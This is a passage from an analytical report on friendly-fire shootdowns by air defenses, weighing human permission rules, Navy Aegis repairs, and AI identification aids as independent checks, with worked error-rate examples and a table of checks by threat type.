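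Drones need a different division, because they range from cheap quadcopters to aircraft the size of a small plane. Grigoraș and Mușat distinguish kinetic weapons, which physically hit the target, from non-kinetic ones such as jammers, and suggest that a system might act by itself where using the weapon carries little risk. For example, an armed force could let the system jam small drones automatically but require a person to approve a missile. If the system then jammed the wrong target, the loss would be a friendly drone rather than a crewed aircraft. However, jamming can also disrupt the navigation of other aircraft nearby.

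### Permission from higher up

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the U.S. Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, required them to get its approval for every launch, even in self-defense. In principle this fixes two parts of the test. The Air Force had a much wider view of where friendly aircraft were, and a crew's doubt or confusion could no longer cause a launch on its own.

But the crew could no longer start an engagement in time, which in Hawley's view "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles. No Patriot unit fired again in that phase of the war, so the absence of further fratricides is weak evidence that the rule worked. The rule also did no visible harm because, as Hawley notes, there were luckily no more ballistic missiles to shoot. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

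The 11 engagements of 2003 give a rough idea of the price. Suppose the rule had applied from the start and had prevented both mistaken shots, and count each as one unit of harm. Suppose also that a missed ballistic missile costs five units, as in the earlier examples, and that permission comes too late for a share *q* of the nine real ones. The rule reduces harm only if

*9 × q × 5 < 2, or q < 4.4 percent*

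Permission would have to arrive in time in more than 95 percent of cases. With only nine incoming missiles, failing to intercept even one would outweigh both mistakes. Some of the missiles might have landed harmlessly, which would strengthen the case for the rule. But the controlling authority might have seen the same false track through the data link and approved the shot that hit the F/A-18.

The balance is very different for a distant aircraft, because the delay from a call does little harm and the call may reach someone who has the flight plan. A commander could also give permission in advance, such as by allowing batteries to fire at confirmed ballistic missiles in a zone that has no friendly flights for the next hour. This moves the check to a time when people can still consult each other. But the permission becomes dangerous if a damaged jet unexpectedly takes a shortcut home through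 the zone.

Requiring crews to get permission before firing also depends on a working communications link, and by Iran's account that link failed for the Tor crew near Tehran. Crews need to have practiced what to do when nobody answers.

### What the Navy changed after the *Gettysburg*

The Navy responded to the *Gettysburg* shootdown with training and a $55 million program of Aegis repairs, which included work on the IFF fault across the fleet. More than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region, and a Navy officer told reporters that this had exposed a number of faults in Aegis software. At the briefing, which TWZ reported on in December 2025, the officer said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

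The repairs restored an independent source and were probably the most valuable change for the money. But equipment develops new faults during long deployments, and repairing the IFF system alone doesn't ensure that the next watch will hear about them.

The training organization also began 15 initiatives under the Navy's center for surface and mine warfare. The officials quoted by TWZ did not list them or give any measure of their effect. Useful measures would include how often and how quickly a watch team notices an unannounced IFF failure in an exercise, and whether a junior sailor who sees a friendly symbol can get a launch stopped. More practice with the carrier group would also help, but it would take up weeks that the cruiser could spend elsewhere.

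### AI as a second source or a second reading

Grigoraș and Mușat propose an identification aid that would compare air tracks with patterns from past operations and quickly alert operators to hostile tracks. They expect it to be faster and more accurate than manual identification, but they report no trial results. The West Point survey can't show how accurate a real aid would be either, because its AI advice was right or wrong at random.

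Whether an AI aid helps with triangulation depends on where its data comes from. An aid that analyzes the radar track gives the operator a second reading of the same evidence. It may correct for a poor classification rule, but it will repeat an error in the track. An aid that examines a camera image or the aircraft's radio emissions can be a second source even if it runs on the same computer, unless that computer has failed.

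Suppose a system labels 10,000 tracks and gets 500 wrong, 400 because the radar data are wrong and 100 because the software misread good data. One AI aid uses the same radar data and correctly labels 95 percent of the tracks whose data are good. Another uses camera images and is right 95 percent of the time, whether the radar data are good or bad.

| | Aid reading the radar data | Aid reading the camera |
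|---|---|---|
| System errors it disputes | 95 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Correct labels it wrongly disputes | 475 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Share of its objections that are right | 17% | 50% |

A developer could truthfully advertise both aids as 95 percent accurate on good data. But the aid that reads the radar data misses all 400 errors that began in the radar, and its agreement may make the operator more confident in a wrong label. That aid also raises five false objections for every correct one, so operators would probably learn to ignore it. A useful trial would report how many of the system's mistakes the aid repeats, as well as its overall accuracy.

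AI could also save time by finding evidence instead of giving a verdict. Software could compare each new track with flight plans, civil broadcasts and the list of returning jets, then tell the operator that a supposed missile is on the path of a delayed departure. The flight plan would be the independent source, and the AI would only point the operator to it. This would help most when the operator has less than a minute, which is too little time to search several databases.

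Grigoraș and Mușat expect the proposal to need large classified archives, more computing power and years of training for the people involved, in addition to the software. Because the aid draws on an archive of past operations, it may give wrong results when an enemy does something new, such as turning a light aircraft into an attack drone. If operators come to rely on the aid, they may lose the skill to notice these errors.

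### Feasible checks by type of threat

The times below come from the shootdowns and worked examples discussed earlier, so they show only the rough scale. Terrain, radar and weapons could change any of them considerably.

| Threat | Typical time | Feasible check | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic missile | About 6 to 43 seconds | Automatic confirmation by a second radar, with a person able to stop the launch | A false track, or an aircraft with a missile's label |
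| Supersonic missile at low altitude | About 5 to 15 seconds | One item already on the screen, such as a list of returning jets | A friendly jet that the crew takes for a missile |
| Supposed anti-radiation missile | Under 10 seconds to about 1 minute | Friendly tracks on a data link, and a strict limit on speed for automatic fire | A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, seen by an isolated crew |
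| Many drones at once | About 7 to 20 seconds each | A camera for doubtful cases, with automatic jamming where it is safe | Too many targets to check, or a friendly drone among them |
| Single slow drone | Up to about 6 minutes | A camera and a list of friendly drone flights | An attacker that resembles a returning drone or a private aircraft |
| Military jet at close range | About 1 minute | An IFF query, a data link, and a camera in clear air | A fault in IFF that nobody has reported to the crew |
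| Airliner near an airport | About 45 seconds to 4 minutes | A civil transponder receiver and flight plans loaded in advance | Evidence that doesn't reach the crew, or that the crew explains away |
| Distant aircraft | About 3 to more than 10 minutes | Flight plans, radio warnings, other units and permission from higher command | A crew that has time to check but sees no reason to |
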